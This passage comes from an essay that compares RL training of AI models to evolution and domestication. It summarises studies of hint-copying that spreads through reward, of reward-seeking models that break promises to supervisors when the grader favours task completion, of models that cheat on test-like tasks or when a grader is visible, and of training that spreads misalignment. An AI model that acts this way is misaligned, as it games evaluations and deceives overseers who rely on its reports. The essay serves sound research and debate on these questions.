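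They think this narrow channel helped make humans kind. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but a few genes could not encode how to fake friendship in every situation. Genes that produced real friends were a simpler solution. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so an AI could learn to sound friendly without caring about anyone. They add that a model can predict what drunk people say without becoming drunk.

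The argument is plausible, but a larger channel also has room for what developers want. It could store a detailed concept of human welfare as easily as a guide to imitating concern for it, and we cannot infer from its size which one training will produce. The essay also makes the contraception example less useful. If these differences matter as much as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, how humans turned out is a poor guide to how an AI will turn out, whether well or badly. They themselves caution against generic biological analogies and recommend using narrow ones with care.

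### Dogs and domestication

A critic of their book argued in 2026 that AI training is more like selective breeding than natural selection. Breeders choose the conditions their animals live in and which behaviour lets those animals reproduce, much as developers choose training data and rewards. People bred dogs to be good companions, and by that standard breeding has mostly worked, even though dogs do not maximise their fitness in every possible environment. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted.

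The same critic sees two advantages for AI developers. Gradient descent makes targeted changes to each parameter, while a breeder has to wait for useful mutations. Developers can also decide what to reward, whereas parents can't stop a child's brain from finding cruelty or cheating enjoyable. But the critic doubts that a superintelligent dog would be safe, because it might replace humans with owners who played with it more.

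The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a related argument that selection becomes less like Darwinian evolution the more that intelligent planners direct it. They are replying to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued that competition among AI systems will favour selfish ones. Even in a ruthless market, they say, companies may select AIs for obedience and lack of aggression, as farmers select livestock. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

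AI training is more like domestication than natural selection in that people choose the target. The comparison is less reassuring about what that target is, because a breeder selects dogs that behave well when the breeder can see them, and a dog that stole food only when alone would pass too. Dogs are not clever enough to exploit the gap between watched and unwatched behavior very far. Researchers can now test directly whether AI models exploit it.

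### Traits that spread with the reward

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found that Price's equation, which biologists use to track changes in gene frequency, also describes RL. Their "population" consists of questions paired with the model's possible answers. Let s be the degree to which an answer shows some trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. The change in the average level of the trait, T, is

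ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

The last term is zero for traits that researchers can recognise from the answer alone, such as flattery, because whether an answer has the trait doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it. Such a trait then becomes more common exactly when training raises the probability of answers that have it, even if the trait isn't in the reward formula.

Suppose a user suggests an answer to each question, and the model copies the suggestion 40 per cent of the time. The suggestions are right 75 per cent of the time, and the model's own answers are right 50 per cent of the time. If one update makes every right answer 10 per cent more likely relative to the wrong ones, copying rises from 40 to 40.6 per cent. If the suggestions are right only 25 per cent of the time, copying falls to 39.4 per cent, even though the grader rewards correct answers in both cases.

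Soubki and colleagues ran this experiment on a small language model with half a billion parameters. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions with hints that were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, and rewarded only correct answers. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight answers to each question. They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Copying a hint that is right half the time works much better than guessing among four options, so copying was a useful proxy in training, as sweetness was for our ancestors.

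The Price equation is not evidence that RL resembles evolution in any deeper way, since it holds for any process that changes the make-up of a population. The arithmetic experiment is better evidence for the weak form of the divergence argument, because its objective was simple, constant and known, and the models still learned something else.

### Following the grader

A model might instead learn the objective too well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, in which a model has some representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

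The researchers separated the two by changing what models believed. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward one way of writing code, called a list comprehension, while another authority prefers an alternative, the for-loop. The other copy read the reverse. The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. If f is the list comprehension, G the grader and D the other authority, the measure is

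grader gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D opposes it − rate of f when D prefers f and G opposes it.

Both copies read about both styles, so a large gap is unlikely to arise just because the documents drew attention to one of them. The team also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one authority. On a set of short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time.

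They then applied the method to several stages of an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and EU law.

A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of promise-breaking:

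| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version often wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing what the grader would reward. Another experiment used a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. Its average grader gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Kimi K2.5, which had similar training, changed much less.

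These results differ from the contraception example, in which people are supposed to have departed from evolution's objective. A model that breaks a promise for a higher score has not departed from its objective in that way. A fully reward-seeking model would be the AI counterpart of Yudkowsky's imagined people who care only about fitness, because it would be honest only when honesty scored well. Sotala may therefore be right that training can keep an AI closer to its objective than humans stayed to fitness. But that objective is the grader's score, which can reward a model for breaking promises that developers wanted it to keep.

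The experiment can also answer a question that human history can't, because nobody can rerun human evolution with fitness and its proxies separated. Højmark and colleagues could make a comparable separation in a model by changing its belief about the grader and keeping its other training the same. They could also compare earlier and later versions of one model. To run the belief experiment on humans, we would have to convince otherwise identical people that evolution favours opposite things and see whether they complied.

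However, the evidence covers only a few models, and the o3 versions were not the model that OpenAI released. On the early version, both sets of documents also reduced promise-breaking well below its usual rate, probably because reading about honesty made the model more honest in general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. This suggests that RL on checkable tasks does not always produce reward-seeking, though it does not refute the original finding, since the two models differ in many ways.

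### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

The difference between models may come from how varied their training was. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it was very unlikely at first.

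A simple calculation shows how training in several environments can favor reward-seeking over shortcuts that each work in only one. Suppose that each round of training doubles the odds of using a strategy that succeeded, relative to strategies that failed. A shortcut starts with odds of 1 to 1,000, and reward-seeking, which works everywhere, starts with odds of 1 to a billion. After 28 rounds in one environment, the odds of both have doubled 28 times, so the shortcut is still a million times more likely. If the 28 rounds are instead divided equally among four environments, each with its own shortcut, the odds of each shortcut double only seven times, to about 1 to 8. The odds of reward-seeking still double 28 times, to about 1 to 4, which makes it more likely than any of the shortcuts.

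This assumes that a model that learns to seek reward in one environment will do so in all of them. It also depends on how likely each motive was at the start, since varied environments would also favour a general wish to help the user if it scored equally well. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies how a model's tendencies before RL affect what RL strengthens, including "rich-get-richer" effects. Developers who instil good motives before RL may therefore give those motives a lasting advantage.

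Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes the general principle in terms close to those of biology. A pattern of thought becomes more common to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected, though some patterns are also more likely from the start. *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of many motives that would do as well as possible in training. A model that wants a high score and one that wants its developers to choose it for release could give identical answers. We cannot tell from the exact reward formula which of these motives a model has, just as we cannot tell from the evolutionary record whether the objective was DNA or the pattern it carries.

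Researchers disagree about how far AI models already aim for high scores. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RL from human feedback, argued in his 2026 Hinton Lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, that current methods produce models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* makes a more qualified claim, that present misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles the pursuit of good results in training and evaluations.

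An experiment at Anthropic suggests that a model can have this motive in some situations and not in others. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated often on tasks that looked like tests. Elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do things it otherwise refused by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible in its environment.

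The effects of other training spread more widely. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it began to praise Hitler and recommend theft. Good behaviour may spread too. In June 2026 OpenAI reported evidence that realistic reinforcement learning can instil traits such as honesty and openness to correction when a small amount of data on those traits is added. All three teams knew what they had trained their models on, but they had to test the models to find out how far the effects would spread.
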